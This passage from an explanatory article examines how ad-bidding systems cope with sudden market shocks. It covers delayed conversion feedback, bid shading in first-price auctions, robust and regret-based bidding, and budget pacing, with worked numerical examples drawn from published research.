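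### Correcting labels in a live system

Many advertising systems update their models continuously and cannot keep refitting them to months of stored clicks. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method developed for such systems at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The system waits briefly after each click, then records the click as a conversion or a failure. If a conversion arrives later, the system adds a second record of the same click, marked as a conversion.

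The extra records distort the data in a known way. Let p again be the true conversion rate, and let r be the share of conversions that arrive after the wait. The method corrects the distortion with importance weights, which make some records count more than others in training:

- weight of a conversion = 1 + p × r
- weight of a failure = (1 + p × r) × (1 − p) / (1 − p + p × r)

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, in which 22.7% of clicks convert. The best wait was about 15 minutes, by which time about 35% of the conversions had arrived. At these rates, 1,000 clicks eventually produce 921 records of failure and 227 of conversion, including 148 added after the wait. Conversions therefore make up only 19.8% of the records, and the weights restore their share to 22.7%.

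In the tests, each model trained on one hour of data and then predicted the next. On the Criteo data, plain updating, without correction, gave less accurate probabilities than no updating at all. The new method closed 68% of the gap between plain updating and an ideal model that knows every outcome immediately. On data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, it closed 47%. Chapelle's model did worse than plain updating on both datasets, which Yang and colleagues attribute to difficulty in fitting it. But Ktena and colleagues found his approach the best of five when they used it with a simple linear model on public data, so the result depends on the set-up. In a live test at Alibaba, the new method raised the conversion rate by 0.7% and the value of sales by 1.8% over the best alternative.

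None of these tests included a shock like that of 2020. One weakness of the design in such a case is that the system does not know p and r, so it has to estimate the weights from older clicks whose outcomes are settled, such as those from a month ago. In the Criteo example, the resulting error would be fairly small. If the true rate fell from 22.7% to 11.3% and the system kept the old weights, the formulas give an estimate of about 12.3%, one percentage point too high.

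The timing of the late records does more harm. Just after the fall, conversions from earlier clicks would still arrive at the old pace. With steady traffic, a model fitted only to the newest records would therefore estimate a rate of about 19%, and its estimate would approach 12.3% only as those conversions ran out.

*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses separate models for conversions on the first day, on the second day, in the rest of the first week and from day 8 to day 30. The first-day model can learn about a change within a day or so, while the model for the last period takes weeks. After a shock, part of the bidder's forecast would therefore be up to date quickly, but a drop in first-day conversions could still mean either that fewer people are buying or that buyers are taking longer.

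Work from 2025 applies the correction to the bidder's running cost per conversion, by adding the conversions still expected from past clicks to those already recorded. On the ordinary Wednesday, the bidder counts 20 actual and 20 expected conversions and calculates the correct cost of $40 instead of $80. After a sudden fall in the conversion rate, however, the expected conversions come from an out-of-date model. If the rate has halved, the bidder counts 10 actual conversions and still adds 20 expected ones. It then calculates a cost of about $53 when the true cost is $80, so the correction can hide part of a real collapse in conversions.

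### How stable conversion rates normally are

Assuming a fixed conversion rate is reasonable for some markets in normal times. Rashid and colleagues tested this assumption on six months of app store data by looking for a time trend in the install rate of each combination of app and search term. The p-value was below 0.05 in 5.23% of the tests, which is about what chance would produce if no rate had changed. Advertisers' bids were less steady. Of the combinations whose bids varied, 12% showed a trend in the bid within a single week, although most of the variation was small.

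This is good evidence against widespread drift in that store, but the test checks for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a sudden drop followed by a recovery. About 29% of the combinations had no installs in the six months, and such sparse data could obscure large changes. Free or cheap apps may also be less affected by a crisis than flights or furniture.

The store's formula gives old and new observations the same weight, which makes sense when rates are stable. An app shown 10,000 times, with 200 installs, has an accurate estimate of 2%. If its true rate then halves to 1%, the estimate will still be about 1.5% after another 10,000 showings.

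## Competitors' bids and bidding for the worst case

The examples so far held competitors' bids fixed while the conversion rate changed. In 2020 both changed, soon after major display exchanges had switched to first-price auctions. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (Gligorijevic, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that these exchanges had no known first-price auctions in January 2017 and used them for nearly all sales by December 2019.

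### The best bid in a first-price auction

Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser, b the bid, and F(b) the chance that the highest competing bid is below b. F is the bid landscape. A win brings a gain of v − b, so:

expected profit = (v − b) × F(b)

Raising the bid by a cent has two effects. It wins a few more auctions, each with a gain of v − b, and it adds a cent to the price of every auction that the bidder would have won anyway. Let f(b) be the density of competing bids at b, which is how fast F rises there. At the best bid the two effects balance, so (v − b) × f(b) = F(b), which gives the rule for bid shading:

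b = v − F(b) / f(b)

Suppose a click is worth $2 and the highest competing bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2. Then F(b) is b/2, f(b) is 1/2, and F(b)/f(b) is b. The rule becomes b = $2 − b, so the best bid is $1. It wins half the auctions and earns an average of 50 cents per auction.

Now some rivals leave, and the range shrinks to between $0 and $0.80. A bid of $0.80 wins every auction, so there is no reason to bid higher. A bidder that relies on the old range still bids $1.00 and overpays by $0.20 a click. In a second-price auction, it would have paid $0.40 on average without changing its bid.

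If the value of a click has also halved, to $1.00, the best bid is $0.50, which wins 62.5% of the auctions and earns about 31 cents per auction. The old bid of $1.00 wins all of them and earns nothing. Since data on prices arrives sooner than data on conversions, a real bidder would probably correct its landscape first, bid $0.80 and earn 20 cents per auction. Correcting only the value would have led to the right bid of $0.50, but only by luck, because when competing bids are evenly spread from zero upwards, the best bid is half the value as long as the range includes that bid.

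Competition can also become harder, as it may have for sellers of exercise equipment. If every competing bid rises by a dollar, to between $1 and $3, and the click is still worth $2.00, the best bid rises from $1.00 to $1.50, and a bidder who stays at $1.00 wins nothing.

### What a bidder can see of competing bids

Bidders don't observe F, so they have to estimate it from past auctions. What they can learn from those auctions depends on the exchange. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies above or below some limit.

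| Auction | What the bidder learns after a win | What it learns after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | The highest competing bid | Only that the highest bid exceeded its own |
| First-price, open | The highest competing bid | The highest competing bid |
| First-price, closed | Only that competing bids were below its own | Only that the highest bid exceeded its own |
| First-price, price shown to losers | Only that competing bids were below its own | The highest competing bid |

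Gligorijevic and colleagues describe open and closed auctions, and *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (2026) studies auctions where only losers see the price. The differences matter when rivals leave. In an open auction, the bidder with the stale $1.00 bid sees at once that competing bids have dropped below $0.80. In a closed auction, it sees its win rate jump from 50% to 100%, but not how far it could cut its bid. Where only losers see the price, it sees no prices because it wins every auction.

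A bidder relying on censored data also misjudges prices in ordinary times. Suppose competing bids are between $0 and $2, as in the original market, and the bidder sees the price only when it wins. It bids $0.50 in 1,000 auctions and $1.00 in another 1,000, and records 500 prices below $0.50 and 250 between $0.50 and $1.00. Two thirds of the recorded prices are below $0.50, but the true share is a quarter.

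Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, corrects this. The price was below $0.50 in 500 of the 2,000 auctions, or a quarter. It was above $0.50 in 750 of the auctions with a $1.00 bid, and the bid still won a third of those. The chance that the price exceeds $1.00 is therefore 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, which is correct. The records contain nothing more about prices above $1.00, so a bidder that has never bid $1.50 has to guess how often it would win.

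Chen lists censored regression and survival models as the usual remedies, and both rely on an assumption about the auctions that the bidder lost. Lin, Zheng and Wu (2024), in *Robust Auto-Bidding Strategies for Online Advertising*, point out that censored regression assumes prices in lost auctions follow the same distribution as prices in won ones. That was true in the example, where the size of the bid was unrelated to the competition, but it may well be false when a bidder bids high for shoppers whom its rivals also want.

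With full price data, a landscape model recovers fairly quickly. Suppose the bidder refits its model every day on the last 30 days of an open auction, and the range shrinks from $2.00 to $0.80 overnight. After one day, a thirtieth of the data is new, and the best bid based on the mixed data is about $0.97, falling to $0.80 after five days. Gligorijevic and colleagues describe such a system at Verizon Media, whose bidding platform received more than 200 billion requests a day and retrained its shading model daily. In live use, their model raised total surplus, the difference between unshaded and shaded bids on auctions won, by 20.5% over the platform's earlier method. They still warned that "one can never step into the same auction twice", because users, budgets and competitors keep changing.

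In a closed auction, a bidder can find out whether a lower bid would win only by trying it. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such trials for Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery company. The model gets a reward for expected profit and a smaller one, divided by the bid's cost, for bids whose outcome is hard to predict. It also produces the bid directly, because the usual method estimates the bid landscape first and then optimises against it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the optimisation and can grow there.

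In a two-week live test on 30% of Meituan's traffic, return on investment rose by 3.4% and the cost per click fell by 4.9%. Removing the trial bids only reduced the share of the best possible surplus that the system captured on Meituan's records from 41.7% to 41.5%. But Huang and colleagues split those records at random, so training and test data came from the same month. Trial bids should help more when the market has just changed, which this test could not show.

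### Temu and Shein leave in April 2025

A large competitor can disappear within days. Temu and Shein, two online retailers that ship cheap goods from China, were among the biggest buyers of American advertising until the United States raised tariffs in April 2025. Temu accounted for 19% of the ads shown on Google Shopping in the US on 5 April and none a week later, according to figures from the marketing agency Tinuiti in The Asia Business Daily's *Trump Tariffs Deal Direct Blow to U.S. Big Tech Advertising Revenues*. Practical Ecommerce's *Temu and Shein Pull U.S. Advertising* (2025), also using Tinuiti's data, reported that Temu withdrew between 9 and 12 April and that Shein first cut its advertising on 15 April. Shein's share was zero on 26 April, according to Modern Retail's *Shein’s impressions on Google Shopping ads in the U.S. have now dwindled* (2025).

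Temu and Shein cut back only partly on other platforms. In The Sun's *Temu, Shein slash digital ads as tariffs end cheap shipping from China*, the research firm Sensor Tower estimates that between 31 March and 13 April Temu spent an average of 31% less per day on six social and video platforms than in the previous 30 days, and Shein 19% less on a similar group. A retailer that competed with Temu on both Google Shopping and Facebook therefore needed a different correction for each in the same fortnight.

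All of these articles rely on the same two firms, and none reports what the remaining advertisers paid afterwards. Google's 2019 switch to first-price auctions did not affect its search auctions, so retailers whose shopping ads appeared among search results probably paid less without having to lower their bids. Their clicks may also have become more valuable, because some of Temu's shoppers presumably went elsewhere. EMARKETER's *Temu and Shein slash Google Shopping ads in response to tariffs* (2025) cites Sensor Tower data in which Temu's daily users fell by 52% between March and May.

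### Choosing the bid with the best worst case

Retraining helps only after the new data arrive. Some researchers therefore look for bids that do tolerably well even if the estimated landscape is wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation is the usual method. Instead of trusting one estimated distribution, the bidder considers every distribution within a certain distance of it. This collection is the ambiguity set, and the distance is its radius. For each possible bid, the bidder works out the lowest expected profit that any distribution in the set would give, and then it chooses the bid for which this lowest profit is highest:

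maximise over b the minimum over all Q in the set of (v − b) × Q(b)

Here Q(b) is the chance of winning with bid b under the distribution Q. The formula is called a max-min problem.

One common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, the average of ln(q/f) under the alternative distribution, where q and f are the densities of the alternative and the estimate. For a single bid, only the chance of winning matters. If the estimate gives a chance F and the alternative a chance q, the smallest distance at which this can happen is:

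q × ln(q / F) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − F))

In the original market, a $1.00 bid wins half the time. With a radius of 0.02, its worst-case win rate is about 40%, so the guaranteed profit is 40 cents per auction. A $1.10 bid should win 55% of the time and 45% in the worst case, which guarantees 40.5 cents, about the best guarantee available. If the estimate was right, the bidder earns 49.5 cents instead of 50.

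The robust bid is higher than the ordinary one. When the value is certain and only the competition is in doubt, the worst case is that rivals bid more than expected, and a higher bid protects against that.

### Lin, Zheng and Wu on censoring and shifts

Lin and colleagues treat censoring and changes over time separately. For censoring, the ambiguity set contains every price that a lost auction could have had. In the worst case, every lost auction had an infinitely high price, so no bid could have won it. Lost auctions then reduce the expected profit of every possible bid by the same proportion and don't affect which bid is best. The robust rule is therefore to fit the landscape to the won auctions alone, which seems to be the mistake that survival analysis corrects.

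The robust rule worked surprisingly well on two public datasets. One, from the Chinese bidding company iPinYou, covers nine campaigns over ten days, and the other holds 30 days of auctions from Criteo. Lin and colleagues trained on the first seven days of the iPinYou data and the first 24 days of the Criteo data, and tested on the rest. In nine of the ten cases, the robust rule earned between 0.1% and 3.3% more than the best of four other methods. In the tenth it earned 4.4% less. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other methods lose more through false assumptions about lost auctions than the robust rule loses through caution.

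These results call for caution because the public data contain neither advertisers' values nor censored prices, so Lin and colleagues simulated both. They also assume that a bidder sees the price it had to beat only when it wins, as in a second-price auction. In an open first-price auction, losers see that price too, and in a closed one, Huang and colleagues note, a winner's payment does not reveal it. A bidder that followed this bidding rule literally would also never bid above the highest price at which it had won, so it could not keep up if stronger competition raised prices.

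For changes over time, Lin and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it moves. Suppose that bids of $1, $2 and $3 win 60%, 80% and 100% of auctions, and that the radius is 0.6. To find the worst case for the $2 bid, the method first shifts the prices just below $2 to just above it, because they have the least far to move, and then shifts some of the lower ones. The win rate drops from 80% to 40%. (The paper gives 20%, but the steps it lists leave 40%.) For a click worth $4, the ordinary choice would be $1, with an expected profit of $1.80. In the worst case that bid never wins, whereas the $2 bid still earns $0.80, so the robust choice is $2. If the original estimate is right, choosing $2 reduces the expected profit by 20 cents, or 11%.

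Adding this protection to the first rule raised profits by between 0.05% and 1.1%. These figures are upper limits, because Lin and colleagues tried different radii and reported the one that earned most on the test data, which a live bidder cannot know in advance. They included a radius of zero, so the reported result could not have been a loss. In a separate simulation with a fixed radius, ordinary bidding generally did better while the real distribution was close to the estimate, and the robust version did better once the distance was large enough. This is to be expected, since the simulated shifts were the worst possible at each distance.

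### Doubting the value as well as the competition

Qu, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Double Distributionally Robust Bid Shading for First Price Auctions*, use two ambiguity sets based on the KL distance, one for the landscape and one for the value of the opportunity. They prove that more uncertainty about competitors raises the bid, while more uncertainty about the value lowers it. The calculation is fast enough for live bidding if the logarithm of F bends downwards throughout, as it does for the lognormal curve that Yahoo's bidding platform fits to prices. Real markets may not meet this condition. At Meituan, Huang and colleagues found that expected profit can have several peaks as the bid rises, in which case a simple search can stop at the wrong one.

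Qu and colleagues tested the method on two million bid requests that Yahoo's platform received from Google's exchange. They used a quarter of the data to choose the radii. First they widened the set for the landscape until total profit peaked, which gave a radius of 0.065 and made the bidder spend 40% more. Then they widened the set for the value until spending returned to its original level, which took a radius of only 0.000019.

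On the other three quarters, the robust bidder obtained 0.34% more value per dollar than the ordinary one. On the largest campaign, it gave up 15,121 wins worth an average of $1.46 per dollar bid and gained 1,717 worth $2.36. But it did worse than the ordinary bidder on three of the five largest campaigns, by up to 1.4%. When Qu and colleagues chose a separate radius for each campaign, the best radius for those three was zero, which makes the robust bidder the same as the ordinary one, and the overall gain rose to 0.65%.

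The gain is small but could be worth having on a platform with more than a billion dollars in yearly revenue. The comparison is fair in that both bidders spend the same amount, but the test replays old auctions, so competitors cannot react. Qu and colleagues also divided the requests at random, so the test measures protection against noisy estimates in a stable market, not against sudden change.

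### The radius that a pandemic would need

Choosing the radius is a known weakness of the method. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which studies a seller who is unsure what buyers will pay, notes that it is often unclear how to set the radius, since a small one protects too little and a large one makes the policy too conservative. If the true distribution lies outside the set, the policy may perform poorly. Lin and colleagues, like Qu and colleagues, choose the radius that earns the most on recorded auctions. If those auctions come from ordinary weeks, the radius will fit the errors typical of such weeks rather than those of a sudden change.

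We can compare those radii with the size of a shock. When an evenly spread range of prices shrinks from $2.00 to $0.80, the KL distance is ln(2.00/0.80), or 0.92, about 14 times Yahoo's radius for the landscape. The 40% price fall in Spain in 2020 would give 0.51 on the same assumption. If prices follow a lognormal curve instead, the distance depends on how widely they vary. A 40% fall gives 0.13 if the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price is 1, but only 0.06, just inside Yahoo's radius, if it is 1.5. Temu's exit could have been a shock of similar size. If Temu was the highest competing bidder in 19% of a retailer's auctions, and those auctions otherwise resembled the rest, the distance is at most 0.21.

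So a set that a company might use could contain a pandemic's fall in prices, but probably not its fall in value. Applied to a predicted rate of 4%, Yahoo's radius of 0.000019 covers a drop to about 3.9%. Covering a drop to 2% would require a radius of 0.0063, more than 300 times as large.

Choosing a much larger radius for the landscape makes matters worse. The table shows the expected profit per auction, in cents, for a click worth $2.00 when the bidder estimates that competing bids lie between $0 and $2.

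| Bid | Estimate is right | Rivals leave ($0 to $0.80) | Rivals bid $1 more ($1 to $3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (ordinary) | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| $1.10 (radius 0.02) | 49.5 | 90 | 4.5 |
| $1.70 (radius 0.92) | 25.5 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Best bid for that market | 50 | 120 | 12.5 |

The radius of 0.92 is just large enough to include the market that rivals have left. But a set that large also includes much tougher markets, and the max-min rule prepares for the toughest. It raises the bid to about $1.70, which halves the profit in normal times and costs 70 cents per auction when rivals leave. It comes into its own when competition hardens, where it earns most of what is possible and the ordinary bid earns nothing. (The last column lies outside both sets, because the estimate gives prices above $2 no chance at all and the KL distance is then infinite. The higher bids help anyway.)

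The radius also has an upper limit under the conditions that Qu and colleagues set. They assume that the platform would win less than half its auctions even if it bid the full worst-case value, which is reasonable for Yahoo, whose overall win rate is around 5%. Under this assumption, no sensible bid wins in the worst case if the radius is above 0.69. Every such bid has a guaranteed profit of zero, so the method can no longer choose between them.

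An airline in April 2020 had reason to bid less, both because clicks had lost value and because competitors had left. An ambiguity set for the value of a click lowers the bid, but one for the bid landscape raises it. Yahoo's procedure balances the two so that spending stays the same, which is the wrong aim in a slump. A company that feared a general collapse in demand would do better to use an ambiguity set only for the value, while a seller of exercise equipment would have needed one only for the landscape.

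### Regret instead of guaranteed profit

Max-min bidding does not account for missed profit. If rivals leave and a bidder pays $1.70 for clicks it could have had for $0.80, its profit is still above the guarantee. Regret, the gap between what a bidder earned and what the best policy would have earned, includes this loss. In the table, the largest regret across the three markets is 20 cents for the $1.00 bid, 30 cents for $1.10 and 90 cents for $1.70, so the ordinary $1.00 bid is the safest of the three by this measure.

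Kumar and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions*, minimise the largest regret over all possible landscapes, so they need neither past prices nor a radius. They recommend the approach for volatile periods, when rapid change makes past data obsolete, and as a starting point for algorithms that then learn from new data. An earlier rule, from Kasberger and Schlag, is to bid half the value. If an advertiser's clicks vary evenly in value between $0 and $1, the largest regret of that rule is 25 cents per auction. This occurs when there is no competition and the advertiser pays an average of 25 cents for clicks it could have had for almost nothing. Bidding about 38% of the value reduces the largest regret by about a fifth, and Kumar and Mouchtaki derive a more complex rule that reduces it further.

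This kind of caution lowers bids, so it suits a market that rivals have left. But if the highest competing bid is also evenly spread between $0 and $1, the 38% rule earns about 6% less than the best policy, which bids half the value.

Algorithms that learn during the campaign have weaker guarantees when conditions change abruptly. Many are guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) points out that this benchmark can be far from the best strategy even when conditions change only mildly. The paper instead measures regret against a benchmark that changes over time, but it can guarantee low regret only if competitors' highest bids are sufficiently regular.

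*Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a bound on losses that includes the Wasserstein distance between each auction's distribution of values and the average distribution, summed over all auctions. If every click is worth $2.00 in the first half of a campaign and $1.00 in the second, each auction's distribution is 50 cents from the average. The bound then allows a loss on the order of 50 cents per auction, which is as much as the bidder in our example earned per auction before the shock.

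Most of this work assumes that the value of a click is known, including that of Lin and colleagues, that of Kumar and Mouchtaki, and *Learning Concave Bid Shading Strategies in Online Auctions via Measure-valued Proximal Optimization* (2025). These three methods therefore do not protect against an outdated conversion forecast. The last of them follows Qu and colleagues but replaces the worst case with a learned distribution over the settings of the shading rule.

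## Keeping to a budget when traffic and prices jump

In the examples so far, the bidder could buy every click that looked profitable. Most advertisers also set a budget, and *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) points out that a budget links all of a campaign's auctions, since a dollar spent on one click can't be spent on another. Budget pacing handles this with a feedback loop. According to *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025), the system sets a spending plan, monitors actual spending and keeps correcting any difference between the two.

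### The pacing loop

Let μ be the profit that a dollar of budget could earn elsewhere in the campaign. Buying a click at price p then costs p plus a lost profit of μ × p, so the click is worth buying only if its value v is at least (1 + μ) × p. In a second-price auction, the bidder wins exactly those clicks, without knowing p in advance, if it bids:

b = v / (1 + μ)

The fraction 1/(1 + μ) is the pacing multiplier. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) describes pacing as a dominant practice for bidding with budgets and states that it falls short of the optimum by at most the value of one item.

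The right μ depends on auctions that have not happened yet, so the bidder starts with a guess and corrects it after each auction:

μ ← max(0, μ − η(ρ − z))

Here ρ is the planned spending per auction, z is the actual spending and η is the step size. Overspending raises μ and lowers the next bid, while underspending does the reverse. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) explains that the multiplier never exceeds one because a bid above the click's value leads to losses. This is why the formula keeps μ from falling below zero.

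Suppose the advertiser has $1,000 for the day and expects 2,000 auctions, so ρ is $0.50. A click is worth $2.00 and μ starts at 0.25, which gives a bid of $1.60. The highest competing bid in the first auction is $1.50, so the bidder wins and pays $1.50, a dollar more than planned. With η = 0.1, μ rises to 0.35 and the next bid is $1.48. That bid loses to one of $1.70. Because the bidder spends nothing, μ drops to 0.30 and the bid rises to $1.54. The bidder wins the third auction and pays $1.40, and μ rises to 0.39. The table shows the same auctions with two other step sizes.

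| Auction | Highest competing bid | Bid with η = 0.01 | Bid with η = 0.1 | Bid with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $1.60 (won) | $1.60 (won) | $1.60 (won) |
| 2 | $1.70 | $1.59 (lost) | $1.48 (lost) | $0.89 (lost) |
| 3 | $1.40 | $1.59 (won) | $1.54 (won) | $1.14 (lost) |
| 4 | | $1.58 | $1.44 | $1.60 |

With η = 1, one ordinary purchase nearly halves the bid, so the bidder misses a click worth $2.00 that it could have bought for $1.40.

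A smaller step size keeps the bid steadier but makes it adjust more slowly after a jump. Suppose every click costs $1.60, so that μ hovers around 0.25 and the bidder wins just under a third of the auctions. If the price then drops to $1.20, the bidder wins every auction and spends $0.70 more than planned each time, until μ reaches about 0.67 and the bid falls to $1.20. This takes about 6 auctions with η = 0.1 and 60 with η = 0.01. With η = 0.01, the bidder overspends by about $42 in total. If it then keeps to $0.50 per auction, the budget runs out about 83 auctions early.

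Sixty auctions pass quickly in a large campaign, so pacing copes fairly well with a fall in prices. Small campaigns have less data. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* lists random traffic, noisy signals and changing markets among the factors that destabilise the feedback loop. A controller with hysteresis generally does not reverse its corrections at every small fluctuation. The paper reports that such a controller performed significantly better in real auctions than an older variable-step system.

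### A budget spent in full on fewer sales

The loop measures only spending. Suppose the price of a click falls from $1.60 to $1.20, as above, and the conversion rate falls from 4% to 2% at the same time, while the model still predicts 4%. The table shows what the $1,000 buys when both changes happen together and when each happens alone, assuming a conversion is worth $50.

| Click price | True conversion rate | Clicks | Conversions | Cost per conversion | Profit |
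|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 4% | 625 | 25 | $40 | $250 |
| $1.20 | 4% | 833 | 33 | $30 | $667 |
| $1.60 | 2% | 625 | 12.5 | $80 | −$375 |
| $1.20 | 2% | 833 | 17 | $60 | −$167 |

In all four cases the bidder spends the full budget, so a pacing report would show nothing wrong. In the last case, conversions drop from 25 to about 17, and each costs $60 instead of $40. Conversions would have dropped further if lower prices had not given the advertiser a third more clicks than before.

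With an up-to-date forecast, the bidder would value a click at $1.00. It would spend nothing at a price of $1.20, μ would drop to zero, and the bid would stay at $1.00. The report would show that the campaign had failed to spend its budget, although the bidder was right not to buy clicks at that price.

Smaller errors can be harmless, though. If the true value of every click is $1.80 and the price is still $1.60, a bidder with a correct forecast settles on a μ of 0.125. One that overestimates the value at $2.00 settles on 0.25, and both bid $1.60. As long as the budget is what limits spending, the loop cancels any error that multiplies all predictions by the same factor. It stops doing so when clicks are no longer worth their price, and it never cancels errors that differ between clicks, because those change which clicks the bidder buys.

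An advertiser that asks for as many conversions as its budget allows, at any price, has no cap on its bid. If the conversion rate halves for every click, even a perfect forecast of the drop doesn't change the final bids, because the budget-control loop scales them back up until the budget is spent.

### When the number of auctions changes

The plan of $0.50 per auction assumes 2,000 auctions. If 4,000 arrive, the bidder still spends $0.50 per auction and runs out of money halfway through. If only 1,000 arrive, half the budget is left over. The loop corrects neither problem, because spending per auction is as planned.

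Planning by the hour helps with the first problem. When traffic doubles, hourly spending also doubles, so the loop lowers the bids. But the busy hour gets no more money than a quiet one, so the bidder misses clicks that are better value than some it buys later.

Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, give the example of an airline on the day news breaks that a COVID travel ban is being lifted. They assume that all the auctions come from one fixed distribution and that the bidder knows only that the number of auctions lies between τ₁ and τ₂. Even the best algorithm can then guarantee only a share of the best possible result, and that share shrinks roughly like 1/ln(τ₂/τ₁) as τ₂/τ₁ grows. This holds even if the auctions are identical and the bidder knows in advance what they will be like, provided that extra spending in any one auction brings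 diminishing returns.

If the range widens from tenfold to a hundredfold, the share that an algorithm can guarantee falls by roughly half. For a method tuned to a single guess of the number, the guarantee is proportional to 1/√(τ₂/τ₁), so the same widening cuts it by more than two thirds.

Their remedy is a schedule of spending targets that change as auctions arrive. For example, a bidder with $1,000 who expects between 1,000 and 4,000 auctions could aim to spend $0.50 in each of the first 1,000, $0.25 in each of the next 1,000 and $0.125 in each one after that. If traffic stops at 1,000 auctions, the bidder has spent $500, twice as much as under an even plan for 4,000. If all 4,000 arrive, the money lasts to the end. The method can also use a traffic forecast, with a setting for how much to trust it.

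### Why no algorithm can handle every change

*Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020) shows that, in stable conditions, the regret from pacing grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions T, written O(√T). With a hundred times as many auctions, the total loss is at most about ten times as large, so the average loss per auction shrinks towards zero.

No such guarantee is possible if conditions can change arbitrarily. Suppose a day has 2,000 clicks, half of them in the morning, and the budget covers 1,000. Each morning click earns 40 cents of profit. Each afternoon click will earn either 80 cents or nothing, and the morning's data give no indication which. Spending the whole budget in the morning forgoes $400 if the afternoon is good, saving it all forgoes $400 if the afternoon is bad, and splitting it evenly forgoes $200 either way. With ten times as many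 clicks, the loss is ten times as large. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, call this the spend-or-save dilemma. Guarantees for changing conditions therefore need either some advance information or a limit on how much conditions change.

### A spending plan from last week's auctions

*Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) takes the advance information from past data. Web traffic on a Monday morning resembles traffic on the previous Monday morning, so one past auction for each coming one may be enough to plan from. The method finds the single μ that would have used up the budget on last week's auctions. The amount this μ would have spent in each auction becomes the target ρ for the matching auction in this week's loop. An earlier method needed so many samples for each period that the advertiser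 would have needed many months of past data.

Reusing last week's μ would be simpler but fragile. In an example adapted from the paper, every click costs $1.00 and the budget covers half of them. Last week, just over half of the clicks were worth between $2.01 and $2.02, and the rest between $1.99 and $2.00, so the best μ was at least 1.01. This week, all clicks are worth between $1.99 and $2.00. A bidder that keeps μ at 1.01 bids just under $1.00, buys nothing and makes no profit, even though click values have changed by at most three cents. A bidder that uses last week's spending as its plan falls behind that plan, lowers μ and soon starts to win.

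Let Pₜ be the joint distribution of the click's value and the highest competing bid in auction t, and let P̃ₜ be last week's version of it. The guarantee is:

regret ≤ C₁√(T log T) + C₂ × Σ W(Pₜ, P̃ₜ)

W is the Wasserstein distance from the previous section. C₂ equals 2(1 + κ), where κ is the highest profit that a dollar can earn. The proof assumes that the auctions are second-price and independent of one another, and that the bidder knows the value of each click when it bids. Click values and competing bids may both change.

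After a large jump, the bound is very loose. Suppose the price again falls from $1.60 to $1.20 while a click stays worth $2.00. The profit and the price of a click each change by 40 cents, so the distance is 80 cents. κ is 0.80/1.20, or 0.67, so C₂ is about 3.3. The bound then allows a loss of about $2.67 for every auction after the jump, though no auction could earn more than 80 cents. This is a worst-case limit, and the loop itself adjusts quickly to a new price. The plan also recovers within a week, because by then the previous week's auctions come from the new market.

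Building the plan requires knowing the highest competing bid in each auction that the advertiser lost. A platform that runs its own auctions has this data, but an outside bidder in a second-price exchange mostly doesn't.

### Plans for first-price auctions

*Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2025) combines pacing with bid shading. The bidder chooses the bid b that maximises (v − (1 + μ)b) × F(b), where F(b) is the share of past competing bids below b. It then updates μ as before, with a step size of η = 1/√T, or about 0.022 for 2,000 auctions.

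Without any forecast, the bidder aims for the same spending in every auction, and its regret is at most:

O(√T) + O(W_T), where W_T = Σ W(Fₜ, F̄)

Fₜ is the distribution of the click's value in auction t, and F̄ is the average of these distributions over the campaign. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* gives a bound of the same form. If the value falls by Δ after a fraction q of the auctions, W_T is 2q(1 − q) × Δ × T. The $1.00 fall halfway through a campaign in the previous section added 50 cents per auction, but the same fall with a tenth of the campaign left adds only 18 cents. W_T doesn't depend on the order of the auctions, so a market that switches between the two values every hour has the same W_T as one that falls once at noon.

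If the advertiser has a spending plan, the bound depends on the quality of the plan instead:

O(√T) + (b_max / 2a) × E, where E = Σ |ρₜ* − ρₜ|

E adds up the differences between the ideal plan ρₜ* and the plan used. Suppose the highest possible value of a click, b_max, is $2.00 and the lowest competing bid, a, is $1.00. If the ideal plan would spend $800 before noon and $200 after, but the actual plan splits the money evenly, then E is $600, and the misplaced money costs at most $600 in profit. Wang and Jiang also prove a lower bound of (b_max − a)/(8a) × E, or $75 here. For any policy, there is some market with the same E where the policy loses at least that much.

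A jump therefore does little harm if the planner predicted it, but in February 2020 nobody foresaw the coming jump. The proof also assumes that the value of each click is known, that the bidder learns the highest competing bid after every auction, and that the distribution of competing bids never changes. Wang and Jiang acknowledge the last assumption and suggest estimating this distribution from recent data only, but they don't analyse that version. Their guarantee covers a fall in demand for one advertiser's product, but not the price falls of 2020 or the departure of Temu.

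They also simulated a jump, with the average value of a click rising from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through campaigns of up to 1,000 auctions. In the longest campaigns, a plan based on the true values lost 2.9 percentage points less of the achievable profit than a standard method without a plan. A plan that got the timing right but anticipated only 60% of the change lost 3.9 points more than the plan based on the true values, so it did about 1 point worse than the standard method.

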